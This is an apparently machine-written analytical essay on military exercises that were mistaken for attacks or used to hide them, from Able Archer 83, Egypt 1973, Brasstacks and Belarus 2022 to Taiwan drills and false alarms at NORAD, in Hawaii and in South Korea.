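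The halt in flights went unnoticed for about a week because it began in midweek and ran into a weekend and then the holiday, so each quiet day had an innocent explanation. Perroots later wrote that he was uncertain what advice he would have given if he had known everything at the time. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". Faster and fuller intelligence might have made a dangerous response more likely in this case, because it would have given American officers better evidence of Soviet preparations without showing whether those preparations were defensive.

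### Whether Soviet leaders feared an attack

In their first formal estimates on the question, written in May and August 1984, US intelligence agencies judged that Soviet leaders did not see "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that talk of war was mostly propaganda against the new missiles. In the May estimate, they reasoned that a government expecting an attack would have alerted far more than a few air units. An *Editorial Note* by State Department historians, in an official collection of documents published in 2021, points out that the agencies also admitted in that estimate that they were uncertain what the leadership thought and how it made decisions.

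The argument based on the alert's small size assumes that Western intelligence would have detected a larger one. Perroots doubted this, reasoning that analysts who had missed a week-long halt in Soviet flights could not be sure they would have noticed other preparations.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reopened the question in 1989 after Perroots sent it his memorandum shortly before retiring. Its staff read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. They concluded that Soviet leaders had come to believe a US first strike was increasingly likely, perhaps under cover of a routine exercise. They also concluded that Washington might unintentionally have put US-Soviet relations "on a hair trigger" in 1983.

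Much of the board's criticism concerned method. It thought analysts should have considered propaganda, a power struggle in Moscow, and genuine fear as possible explanations, then estimated how likely each was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. The board accepted that in 1984 a reasonable analyst might have thought propaganda or a power struggle the most likely explanation, but wrongly dismissing fear would have been much more dangerous than wrongly dismissing propaganda.

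The board had little direct evidence of what Soviet leaders thought. It did not interview Soviet officials, but recommended that others do so. Miles objects that American analysts' views of Soviet thinking cannot establish what Soviet leaders believed. He traces most accounts of a near-war to Gordievsky, who said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its stations a telegram reporting an alert at American bases. No one has found a copy. The evidence for the Soviet alert in East Germany and Poland, however, comes from American intercepts rather than from Gordievsky, who did not know about that alert.

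Before Miles, sceptical historians, including Vojtech Mastny in *How Able Was "Able Archer"?* (2009), had drawn on the archives of former Warsaw Pact states. According to Torigian's *Article Review 1024* (2021), they argued that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was imminent and never considered striking first.

The records Miles adds show that Soviet allies knew about the exercise in advance. East Germany's defence minister briefed his country's leader in mid-September and expressed no alarm. An East German military overview said the nuclear escalation served the aims of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the real world. The overview's title names another exercise, Wintex/Cimex 83, but Miles says it covers both. The Czechoslovak report gave Able Archer barely more than a page. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, reported no sign of preparations for war.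 Soviet officers were listening to an hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release circuits and believed they would recognise a real order.

This is good evidence that much of the Warsaw Pact recognised Able Archer 83 as an exercise. It is weaker evidence about the Soviet high command, because most of its files remain closed and its officers may not have shared their worries with allies.

Soviet testimony is mixed, and both sides of the debate quote the same witnesses. Yesin said his colleagues knew that NATO was holding an exercise but "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a strike. He remembered nervous commanders, updates every six or eight hours, and the chief of the General Staff in a protected command post, but he thought tension was lower than during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist on the General Staff, recalled frightening moments in 1983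 but no sense of an immediate threat, and he suspected the KGB of exaggerating. Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, remembered a "pre-wartime period" in which his department kept someone on duty every night. The soldiers seem to have been calmer than the party officials and spies, as one might expect from Yarhi-Milo's work on how different institutions read an adversary.

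Akhromeyev said in 1990 that he did not remember Able Archer. This counts for less than it seems to, because Soviet officers generally knew the exercises as Autumn Forge, which he did remember and considered among NATO's most dangerous. Dmitry Ustinov, the defence minister, wrote in Pravda eight days after the exercise that NATO's manoeuvres were becoming hard to tell from preparations for aggression, though he had propaganda reasons to say so. A confidential General Staff journal repeated the point to military readers three months later, but attributed part of it to "Western military observers".

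The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, met on 15 and 24 November and, according to Miles, discussed neither the exercise nor a surprise attack. The National Security Archive replies that Andropov, who was gravely ill, made important decisions from his hospital bed. Miles answers that Andropov's security detail recalled no emergency visits, and that the Politburo did hold an emergency meeting when the airliner crisis began in September. The minutes are not conclusive, but they make it unlikely that the whole leadership thought an attack was about to begin.

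Miles also notes that the Warsaw Pact ended its alert on 9 November, the day of the first simulated nuclear strikes. Leaders who feared that the exercise disguised a real attack would hardly have relaxed then. This is a good argument, but it depends on dates that are only about a day apart. The board reported that the suspension of flights lasted until 10 November, and American photographs from about 9 November still showed fully armed fighters on air-defence alert.

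Soviet commanders could have thought an attack very unlikely and still have armed some aircraft, because being caught unprepared would have been much worse than mounting a limited alert. This reading fits most of the evidence. If they reasoned this way, they had not misread the exercise. Fear of war in general was more widespread. In June 1983, Andropov warned Averell Harriman, a visiting former American ambassador, that war could come through miscalculation. Yet two years earlier he had told East Germany's security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war".

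The dispute has continued since the release of Perroots's memorandum in February 2021. Miles (2021) restated his case a month later in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. The State Department's historians concluded in their *Editorial Note* that the Soviet military "unquestionably" reacted differently than to earlier exercises, but that the reason "remains unclear". In 2025 the department removed the note and the memorandum from the online volume after a court upheld the CIA's refusal to release an original copy of the memorandum. The National Security Archive reposted both, along with a CIA study it had obtained. It interprets the new records as evidence of genuine fear among Soviet commanders, but the CIA study leaves unresolved how far the war scare was real and how far parts of the Soviet state had created or used it for their own ends.

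### How close war was

No known document shows a Soviet leader ordering or proposing a first strike in November 1983. The National Security Archive, which has done much to publicise the danger, acknowledges that there is no evidence of an "imminent" Soviet launch. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought that some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or counter-attack a NATO strike. But forces can prepare for either without any decision to attack, and the historian Simon Miles argues that a pre-emptive strike would have needed the Politburo's involvement.

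The main danger was escalation. Gordievsky reported that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to start from State Orange, one of NATO's stages of alert, and the exercise was simulating that stage when Minter asked about a real alert. Had Perroots advised one, Soviet intelligence would have seen American aircraft being armed at the very stage when Moscow expected an attack. Soviet commanders might then have extended their own alert, giving the Americans a reason to raise theirs further. Two CIA officials who replied to Perroots's memorandum agreed that another officer in his position might have recommended a real alert, with "serious escalatory consequences".

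Nobody knows how likely this chain of events was. Perroots himself wrote that it was uncertain how close war came "or even if that was a possibility at all".

The peaceful outcome of Able Archer 83 does not prove that nuclear rivals can safely ignore such exercises. Torigian finds Miles's account persuasive but asks how hard a test the exercise was, since similar ones took place every year and the details of this one did not surprise the Warsaw Pact. A rival with poorer intelligence, or one facing an unfamiliar exercise, might react differently.

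### Notice and exercise design after 1983

After reading about the Soviet reaction, Thatcher told British officials to urgently consider how to talk to the Americans about possible Soviet misunderstandings. The Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office then drafted a proposal, quoted in IBTimes' *Revealed*, that NATO routinely tell the Soviet Union about exercises "involving nuclear play".

Washington was less receptive. According to Jones and colleagues, the State Department gave the British ambassador a sceptical account of the evidence. Some American officials suspected London of using the scare to make Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles. The department also asked for a version of the May 1984 estimate to share with NATO allies, but that version left out Able Archer and the Soviet response. The governments that had taken part in the exercise therefore learned nothing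 from the shared version about how the Soviets had reacted.

A March 1984 memorandum from the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates US intelligence estimates, shows that some American officials did favour warning Moscow about future nuclear exercises. Colin Powell, then an aide to the defence secretary, wrote that Night Train 84, a planned worldwide nuclear exercise, could show strength of purpose but could also look like an intent to use nuclear weapons.

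Notifying Moscow of the dates alone would probably have changed little in 1983, because the Warsaw Pact already knew the exercise was coming. It might have helped more to tell Moscow that the messages would follow a new format and simulate a rising alert, but NATO would have been reluctant to reveal much about its nuclear procedures. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of major strategic exercises.

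Perroots suggested the simpler change of moving the exercise away from 7 November. The holiday that day gave analysts an innocent explanation for the lack of Soviet flights, and he thought this created a warning problem "that can never be solved" as long as the exercise and the holiday coincided. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended reviewing how the United States managed both its exercises and its intelligence collection. It also found that the officers running Able Archer had handled the alert well, but had acted on instinct and had received no guidance on what changes in Soviet thinking might mean.

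The effect on Reagan is harder to judge. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that Washington should tell them it had no such intention. The entry does not mention Able Archer, and no President's Daily Brief reported the exercise or the Soviet response while it was under way. When Reagan read a CIA summary of Soviet military activity in June 1984, he called the events "really scary". Some historians believe that the scare helped persuade him to seek better relations. But his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said in 1988 that Reagan had long planned to rebuild American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second, and that he thought Soviet fear was either irrational or faked.

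## Exercises that hid an attack or seemed to

Able Archer 83 ended peacefully, but armies that had announced exercises went on to attack in October 1973 and February 2022. In the winter of 1986–87, an Indian exercise called Brasstacks led India and Pakistan to mobilise against each other, and Indian generals later disagreed about its purpose.

| | Egypt, 1973 | India, 1986–87 | Russia and Belarus, 2022 |
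|---|---|---|---|
| What was visible | Convoys, ramparts and boat slips at the Suez Canal | India's largest exercise so far, near Pakistan | Russian units in Belarus, and others around Ukraine |
| What observers believed | Israeli intelligence saw a routine exercise | Pakistan was uneasy at first and alarmed by January | NATO feared an invasion |
| What the organiser intended | Attack | Disputed, probably training | Attack |
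| What it told others | Exercise dates, in the press | That troops would move, with few details | Exercise dates |
| What followed | Surprise attack on 6 October | Mobilisation, then a negotiated withdrawal | Invasion on 24 February |

### Egypt, October 1973

Israel had held the Sinai peninsula since 1967, with the Suez Canal as the front line. Reservists made up most of its army, so it needed enough warning of an attack to call them up. Egypt had often exercised near the canal, and its newspapers announced that a new exercise, Tahrir 41, would run from 1 to 7 October, according to an account excerpted on the annotation site Hypothesis.

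According to The Forward, Israeli lookouts saw large convoys entering the Egyptian lines, sand ramparts rising every day, and troops preparing paths down to the water for rubber boats in dozens of places. General Albert Mendler, who commanded the only armoured division in Sinai, thought this looked like war. On the Syrian front, according to the account on Hypothesis, aerial photographs showed 850 tanks in forward positions, up from 250 in May.

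The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry into the 1973 war, found that military intelligence analysts took the Syrian deployment for a defensive one and the Egyptian deployment for an exercise like earlier ones, although the forces were larger than ever before. It attributed this mainly to a fixed belief, which became known as "the conception", that Egypt would not start a war until its air force could strike deep into Israel and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.

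Recent experience also supported the calmer interpretation. Israel had gone on alert in May 1973, when Egypt last seemed ready to attack. The alert was expensive and no attack came, which hurt the credibility of those who had feared one. According to the account on Hypothesis, Arye Shalev, the head of intelligence research, reminded Prime Minister Golda Meir in October that his service had been right in May, and again told her that the risk of war was low.

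Some officers suspected that the exercise was cover for an attack. The Wilson Quarterly (2014) reports that many remembered how the Soviet Union had used manoeuvres to hide its preparations for invading Czechoslovakia in 1968. They repeatedly asked Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, to switch on the "special means", a set of secret listening systems. He refused until the morning of 6 October. The defence minister and the chief of staff were reassured because they mistakenly thought the systems were already on and had picked up nothing important.

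The best warning came from a spy, Ashraf Marwan, who was a senior aide to Egypt's president. On 4 October 1973, JTA reports, he told his Israeli handler that the Egyptian army would soon use an exercise to launch a surprise attack. Most officers could not have given this warning, because at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know that day that an attack was coming, according to inquiry records described in The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*.

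Zeira finally gave warning at about 4.30 a.m. on 6 October. He expected the attack at 6 p.m., but it came at about 2 p.m., before the reserves could mobilise in good order. The Agranat Commission thought the chief of staff should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of that week, and extensive mobilisation by the morning of 5 October even if Egypt's intentions were still unclear. In effect, it judged that he had set his threshold for acting too high. He had done so partly because Zeira had promised that there would always be enough warning. The commission found no grounds for that promise.

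Historians disagree about how much the exercise contributed to the surprise. Ahram Online's *Strategic deception in the October War* credits a deliberate Egyptian deception plan. Some scholars in Israel suspect that Egyptian writers exaggerated the plan's importance after Israeli publications showed how well the cover story had worked. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* questions the commission's emphasis on the conception, because military planners need working assumptions.

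American analysts also failed to predict the attack, though they had less at stake. According to CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, they expected Arab military weakness to prevent an attack and did not explore whether leaders might risk defeat for political ends. *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976) describes a similar Israeli theory that the borders of 1967 were so secure that no enemy would try a full-scale attack. Analysts in both countries had reasons to expect peace that did not depend on the exercise. The exercise probably worked as cover because it let them fit what they saw to what they already believed.

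### India's Brasstacks exercise, 1986–87

Brasstacks began with map and command-post exercises in 1986 and was to end with large manoeuvres in the Rajasthan desert early in 1987. In a paper circulated with a memo from Richard J. Kerr (1986), the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, analysts expected about 150,000 troops, 1,500 tanks and 500 artillery pieces. Similar manoeuvres in earlier years had involved about 100,000 troops. Other accounts give much higher troop figures for Brasstacks, up to the 600,000 that Dawn reported, perhaps because they also count forces outside the training area.

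The CIA analysts thought India was training. The exercise fitted the army's normal annual cycle, and the new army chief, General Krishnaswami Sundarji, wanted to shake up senior officers whose experience was mainly with infantry. The training area lay about 400 kilometres south of the usual invasion routes, across the widest stretch of desert on the border. India was not moving enough artillery and air defence units to support a campaign, nor was it stockpiling ammunition and fuel near the front.

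The CIA analysis *India-Pakistan*, dated 6 December 1986, listed what India would probably do if Brasstacks were cover for an attack. It would move the remaining parts of the exercise units out of their garrisons, requisition large numbers of civilian vehicles and raise the readiness of all its forces. Analysts thought the best moment to attack would be before the manoeuvres began, when the units had assembled but had not yet left for the Rajasthan desert, where they would be badly placed for a major war.

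Pakistan's army had reason to worry about the size of the exercise, the concentration of tanks and the use of live ammunition. Pakistan also complained that India had not given the official notice the two countries had agreed on. Chari (2003), in *Nuclear Crisis, Escalation Control, and Deterrence in South Asia*, adds that the original plan had the exercise running from east to west, towards Pakistan.

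*Krishnaswamy Sundarji* (Sharma, 2026), which draws on Probal Dasgupta's new biography of the general, reports that India's director of military operations told his Pakistani counterpart that troops would move to Rajasthan. It also reports that Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi assured Pakistan's prime minister in November that India was not planning an attack. Chari, however, writes that India gave no details of the exercise. The two claims are compatible, and together they may explain why the contacts did so little to reassure Pakistan, which knew that the troops were coming but had few facts against which to check their behaviour.

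Communication then got worse. The two armies had a telephone hotline for such occasions, but according to Chari neither used it after 8 December. *Brasstacks and Beyond* (Bajpai, Chari and colleagues, 1995) found that each side suspected the other of using it to deceive. A hotline is only useful in a crisis if both sides think a lying caller will be found out.

The CIA paper circulated in November had also suggested that Pakistanis were voicing alarm partly to win more American military aid. Senior officials in Islamabad said they expected no attack, and they had kept their travel plans. But the Pakistani army took the possibility seriously. It held its own winter exercises, and its southern reserve stayed in the field after they ended in December. Troops in the north later moved to where they could threaten part of the Indian Punjab or cut Kashmir off from the rest of India. In response,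 India rushed troops to the border by air and land.

Each side now had a real deployment to worry about, and poor intelligence made the other's look worse. In an oral history published by ADST (2017), an association of American diplomats, the State Department official Grant Smith recalls that India lost track of a Pakistani armoured division and thought it was close to the border. It was farther back, guarding against an Indian advance. The United States told India that the division was not where India thought, without revealing its true position. Robert Oakley, who worked on the region at the White House, remembered checking alarming reports for both governments and usually finding them exaggerated.

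By the end of January, the danger had more to do with accidents than with the exercise. CIA's *India-Pakistan* (1987), dated 31 January, reported that Indian patrols had strayed into Pakistani territory at least twice that month, and that the deployments left less time to contain a clash. Analysts still thought both armies were mainly defending themselves, because neither had made the logistic preparations for an offensive. A later CIA analysis, *India-Pakistan* (1987), from 9 February, compared the two armies against a list of warning signs:

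| Sign of a coming attack | Pakistan | India |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured forces in position to invade | Both armoured divisions in the field, one due to return | Strike forces still in the desert |
| Air force dispersed and resting | Planning a national exercise | Still training |
| Warships at sea | Fleet in Karachi | Most ships in port |
| Busy ammunition depots | No significant activity | Minor activity at two depots |
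| Civilian trucks, trains and hospitals mobilised | No significant activity | Some trucks, and priority for military trains |

The crisis had already begun to ease. Pakistan's prime minister telephoned Gandhi, talks opened in Delhi on 31 January, and on 4 February the two governments agreed that each would withdraw about 60,000 troops from one northern sector within 15 days. They also agreed to remove border mines and close temporary airfields, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India, Pakistan to Cut Forces on Border*. The CIA's *Pakistan-India* (1987) reported that Pakistan's president, Zia-ul-Haq, had apparently overruled his commanders to pull back an armoured division in return for a vague Indian promise. India refused to change the exercise, but its foreign secretary said the talks had left Pakistani officials much less worried about it. In 1991 the two governments made a firmer agreement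 on advance notice of exercises.

Opinion remains divided over whether India had only wanted to train its army, Dasgupta says in The Free Press Journal's *India's Most Dangerous Decade* (2026). P.N. Hoon, who led the army's Western Command, wrote that Brasstacks had the "larger aim of waging a war" and that Gandhi did not know how far things had gone. Sundarji maintained that India did not intend to attack in January, though it was ready to strike deep into Pakistan if Pakistan attacked first. According to a journalist's account, Sundarji secretly planned to provoke such an attack so that India could cripple Pakistan before it had a nuclear weapon, but Chari notes that no other source corroborates this. Bajpai and colleagues nevertheless concluded that India might have had "larger, open-ended goals".

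The logistical evidence suggests that the exercise was meant for training. India would have needed ammunition and fuel near the front whether it planned to start a war or hoped to provoke one, and American intelligence found no such stocks in November and little sign of them in February. The evidence is not conclusive, because the CIA also thought India could launch a major invasion within 48 to 72 hours if it made no effort to hide its preparations. Sundarji's plans may also have gone further than Gandhi's, in which case India had no single intention.

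Pakistan's response was reasonable given how little it knew, and so was India's response to Pakistan. Bajpai and colleagues thought the crisis probably led Pakistan to turn its nuclear programme towards making weapons.

In 1990 India and Pakistan had another scare, over Kashmir and troops who had stayed in the field after exercises. India worsened it by sending reinforcements quietly, which may have made Pakistan greatly overestimate the size of the force. But this time India invited American military attachés to visit its bases, and they found its armoured and strike forces in their peacetime positions. Attachés in Pakistan made similar visits. According to Chari, their reports reassured both governments.

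### Russia and Belarus, February 2022

Russia and Belarus announced the exercise Allied Resolve in mid-January 2022, just after a week of talks between Russia and Western governments. Its main phase was to run from 10 to 20 February. SLDinfo's *Allied Resolve 2022 Exercise* (2022) quotes an expert on Russian television who presented the exercise as a show of unity against NATO pressure. PISM's *Before the Invasion* (2022) records that Russian troops stayed in Belarus when the exercise ended. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

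Many observers had been suspicious of the exercise from the start. On its first day, *Russia Launches Belarus Military Drills as West Fears Ukraine Invasion* (Brown and Zaks, 2022) reported that NATO called the deployment a "dangerous moment" for European security. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service judged that Russia had organised the exercise to justify or provide cover for sending some 20,000 troops to Belarus. *Atlantic Council Experts* (Tirpak and Mahshie, 2022) reported that, in late January, most members of an expert panel thought Russia would have enough forces to invade within a month.

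These observers had much more evidence than the exercise itself. Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops around Ukraine, and Estonian intelligence saw it bringing munitions, command units and full logistic support towards the border. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia's Military Exercise in Belarus Prepares for War* noted that the deployment to Belarus was the largest since the Soviet Union broke up and included units from Russia's far east. A country can mass troops for many purposes, but it has less reason to move ammunition to several of a neighbour's borders at once.

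The units in Belarus also looked ready to fight. Jamestown Foundation's *Allied Resolve 2022* pointed out that they were at full strength, unlike much of the build-up elsewhere, and had substantial support units. It also cited reports of blood supplies and field hospitals, and said that participation in the Vienna Document, Europe's main agreement on military transparency, had been suspended until the end of February. The Atlantic Council's *Russia's joint exercise with Belarus reveals what a Ukraine invasion would look like* noted that the exercise gave Russia cover to set up field medical services and stations for fuelling and repairing vehicles. Genuine exercises need some of these things too, so their scale and timing mattered more than their presence.

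The American and British governments warned publicly that an invasion was coming, but others with much of the same evidence were more doubtful. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, told Le Monde in March 2022 that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much. American analysts had reasoned similarly about Egypt in 1973. Such estimates help predict an attack only if the attacker roughly shares them.

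Even analysts who recognised the exercise as a deception were unsure what it was hiding. The Jamestown Foundation thought Russia might attack directly from Belarus, or might be using the exercise to distract from troops elsewhere. The cover story convinced few Western governments, but it may still have been useful to Russia because it gave Belarus a public reason to admit the troops and let Moscow deny that it had decided on war.

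### Chinese drills around Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory, and its armed forces now operate around the island every day. On 29 December 2025 they began an exercise called Justice Mission 2025, the sixth major round of drills since 2022. Dawn's *China launches war games around Taiwan as island vows to defend democracy* reports that the armed forces announced five live-fire zones around the island for the next day and said they would practise hitting mobile targets on land and attacking from several directions. Chinese state television said the drills would focus on sealing off Taiwan's ports at Keelung and Kaohsiung. Infobae's *Taiwán pone en marcha ejercicios de combate de cinco días* (2026) calls the exercise the most extensive Chinese manoeuvres around Taiwan on record.

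Chinese and American officials describe these drills differently. A Chinese military spokesman called Justice Mission a "serious warning" to supporters of Taiwanese independence and to outside powers. The timing fits that description, since Washington had announced arms sales to Taiwan worth $11.1 billion only 11 days earlier. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, had described earlier Chinese manoeuvres as rehearsals for taking the island by force. Taiwan's defence ministry prepares for the possibility that China will suddenly turn a drill into an attack. It put its forces on high alert during Justice Mission and included this scenario in a five-day exercise in June 2026.

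A blockade drill can pressure Taiwan's government and train Chinese crews at the same time, and a series of such drills would make it easier to disguise a real blockade later. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the public record which purpose matters most. Political timing suggests pressure and realistic targets suggest rehearsal, but a drill meant as cover might look like all the others until it was nearly over.

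Frequent military activity makes it harder to tell an exercise from an attack. According to Semafor's *Taiwan announces combat readiness drill*, five or six Chinese warships are now around Taiwan almost all the time. On the day the ministry announced its June exercise, it also reported 21 Chinese aircraft near the island, including fighters and tankers, which Beijing said were training over the open sea. Ships and aircraft that are always present make the warning signs of an attack easier to miss, and they would have less distance to cover in one. Taiwanese officials quoted in Chung's *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (2026) say these operations leave the armed forces less time to respond.

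Taiwan has responded by practising faster troop deployments. The June exercise used real troops, equipment and terrain instead of a set script. Forces that can deploy quickly, like Schelling's survivable missiles, let a government wait for better evidence. But China might read such deployments as hostile, especially if they happen during one of its own drills. Investors have so far treated China's drills as routine, and Taiwan's stock index rose to a record on the first morning of Justice Mission.

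### What case histories leave out

Historians write about Tahrir 41 because it ended in a war and about Brasstacks because it nearly did. Governments rarely investigate exercises that end quietly. The famous cases are therefore useful for learning how an exercise can hide an attack, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens.

Exercises that passed uneventfully are easy to find. The Stimson Center notes that large Indian exercises in 2012 and 2015 caused considerable concern but no crisis. In May 2022, less than three months after the invasion of Ukraine, Belarusian troops again left their garrisons for exercises. According to The Washington Times (2022), British military intelligence judged that this fitted "seasonal norms" and that Russia would probably exaggerate the threat to keep Ukrainian forces in the north. The Moscow Times' *Belarus Announces Snap Combat Readiness Drills*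 (2022) reported that in December Belarus ordered its troops to move and set up river crossings at short notice. Neither Belarusian exercise turned into a new attack from Belarus.

A study of surprise attacks alone might find that most began under cover of an exercise, but judging how likely an exercise is to hide an attack also requires knowing how many similar exercises ended without one. The same problem affects warning signs. The boats Egypt moved to the Suez Canal in 1973 and the blood supplies Russia moved to Belarus in 2022 look decisive in hindsight, but few people have counted how often armies have made such preparations and then not attacked.

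It can also be hard to tell whether an alarm was false. Israel's alert in May 1973 may have been a correct warning of an attack that was then postponed, like the early warnings of Hitler's attack in the west, or Egypt may not have been ready to attack. Only Egyptian records could show which was true, and most Israeli officials had to judge the next exercise without knowing.

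## Drills taken for attacks, and attacks taken for drills

An adversary has to guess whether it is watching an exercise, while people inside the organisation holding it should have been told. But the notice that a simulated warning or training flight is an exercise often reaches them separately, such as in a phone call or an attachment. If that notice goes missing, they have only the warning or the flight to judge by.

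### NORAD, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979 a test scenario showing a Soviet missile attack appeared on the live warning displays at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. NORAD's computers automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they would have done with a real one. The White House file *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter.

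NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, and began the procedures for a mass missile raid. The Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, an emergency discussion one level below the one that includes the president. But within 60 seconds, officers there and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, had noticed that the warning conflicted with the sensor data. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but radars that were working normally detected no missiles and satellites detected no launches. The conference judged the warning false in less than six minutes.

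Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report for the US Senate, explained how such cross-checks work. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars track the missile, so a single fault is unlikely to cause false warnings from both. The sensors for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to each command post as well as through NORAD, so test data inside NORAD's computers could not contaminate the direct feeds.

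According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off in response to the false warning, as did the airborne command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war, although the president was not on board. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any nuclear force to raise its readiness. Brown had a reason to be reassuring, but he was writing in secret to a president who could easily check what he said.

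Software for testing NORAD's computers had somehow transferred its simulated attack to the live display. Investigators spent four months trying to reproduce the failure. In a letter published by the National Security Archive, NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, admitted that they could not, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. The cause was therefore less clear than newspapers suggested when they reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape.

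NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of money. After the false alarm, Brown reported that the test computer could no longer be connected to the main system without warning everyone concerned. NORAD also got a separate test centre away from its headquarters, at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The separate centre is the stronger safeguard because it still works when someone forgets to give the warning.

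Brown thought the incident was reassuring on the whole, since people and independent sensors had caught the mistake before it did serious harm. Scott Sagan was less reassured, arguing, in the National Security Archive's summary, that the same alarm could have ended worse if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The cross-checks would still have worked, but officers might have acted before the results came in.

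The Soviet leadership learned of the false alarm, and Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter. In a message published as *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter*, he said the news would cause "extreme anxiety" in any responsible leader. American officials replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the reply was a mistake. In a memo published by the National Security Archive, he asked whether Washington would not also worry if it learned of a similar alert in the Soviet Union. An alarm inside one military can create a problem with its rival, because the rival can see aircraft taking off but cannot see the test data that prompted the takeoff.

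### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

MPR News (2018) reported that at 8:05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a supervisor finishing the night shift at Hawaii's emergency management agency started a missile drill without notice during a shift change. The recorded message he played to the day shift included the words "Exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the text of a live alert, including the sentence "This is not a drill."

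One officer on the day shift said in a written statement that he had heard the second phrase but missed the first. At 8:07 he sent a real alert to phones and broadcasters across the state, warning people of an incoming missile and telling them to take shelter. Others in the room heard the same recording and understood it was a drill. The officer refused to be interviewed by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, so its investigators could not fully test his account, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*.

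The agency blamed "human error" that day, which was true but explained little. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, found that the officer's main error was failing to hear or understand that the message was a test. It also found that the two shift supervisors had misunderstood each other, which left the drill without proper supervision, and that the agency let one person send a missile alert without confirmation from a second. If confirmation had been required, a colleague who had heard the whole recording could have stopped the alert.

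The agency posted its first public correction of the false alert on social media at 8:20. Inside Towers' *Lessons Learned Over Hawaii's False Missile Alert* reports that the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert systems that had carried the original warning. Anyone who had received the alert by phone and did not check social media could therefore have believed a missile was coming until about 8:45.

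The FCC advised agencies to stop using "this is not a drill" in drills. The phrase's only purpose is to distinguish real alerts from practice ones. If drills use it as often as real warnings do, hearing it gives people no evidence about whether an alert is real.

### 11 September 2001

On the morning of 11 September 2001, NORAD was due to continue an exercise called Vigilant Guardian, which simulated an attack by Russian bombers. At 8:37:52, an air traffic controller in Boston told NORAD's north-eastern sector that hijackers had taken an airliner and were heading for New York. The person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The controller replied that it was not an exercise or a test.

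The 9/11 Commission, the official US inquiry, looked into whether the exercise had slowed the response. General Ralph Eberhart, NORAD's commander, testified that adjusting to the real situation took about 30 seconds. The Commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because extra staff were already on duty.

Even if the exercise did delay the response by 30 seconds, this would not have affected the first plane, American Airlines Flight 11, which hit the World Trade Center at 8:46. The nearest alert fighters, 153 miles from New York, were not airborne until 8:53. Other problems caused longer delays. About 13 minutes passed between the hijackers' first radio transmissions and the call to the military. The hijackers had also turned off the plane's transponder, so the officer directing the fighters did not know where to send them. The military heard about the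 second plane, United Airlines Flight 175, at about the moment it struck.

Miles Kara, a former member of the Commission's staff, writes in *9-11: Exercise Vigilant Guardian* that nobody was sending simulated events to the sector that morning, but that its simulated radar feed was still partly on. In principle, the feed could have confused staff who were searching their screens for the hijacked plane, but Kara agrees with the Commission that the exercise did not interfere with the response.

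Earlier exercises may have done more harm by teaching the wrong lessons. NORAD's planners had practised against terrorists who used aircraft as weapons, but they assumed the planes would come from abroad, leaving time to identify them and send up fighters. A White House tabletop exercise in 1998 came closer, with terrorists loading a Learjet with explosives and taking off on a suicide mission to Washington. Military officials said they could send fighters after it but would need orders from the top to shoot it down.

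It was sensible to begin the call by asking whether the report was real. The sector was expecting simulated emergencies, so it would have been wrong to assume either answer, though dismissing a real report as part of the exercise would have been a much worse mistake. Asking took seconds, and the caller knew the answer.

### South Korea, 30 July 2026

On 30 July 2026, South Korean troops near the North Korean border detected an unidentified drone and prepared to shoot it down. It was a Stalker, a small reconnaissance drone that US Marines were flying in a joint exercise with South Korean marines. The Korea JoongAng Daily's *Military reviews communication lapse after U.S. drone mistaken for unidentified aircraft* reported that front-line units did not know about the exercise. They declared Durumi, the alert for hostile drones, and deployed air defences. Residents received text messages telling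 them to take shelter or leave. The Straits Times' *South Korea evacuates border residents after US drone mix-up* reported that it took about an hour to establish that the drone was American.

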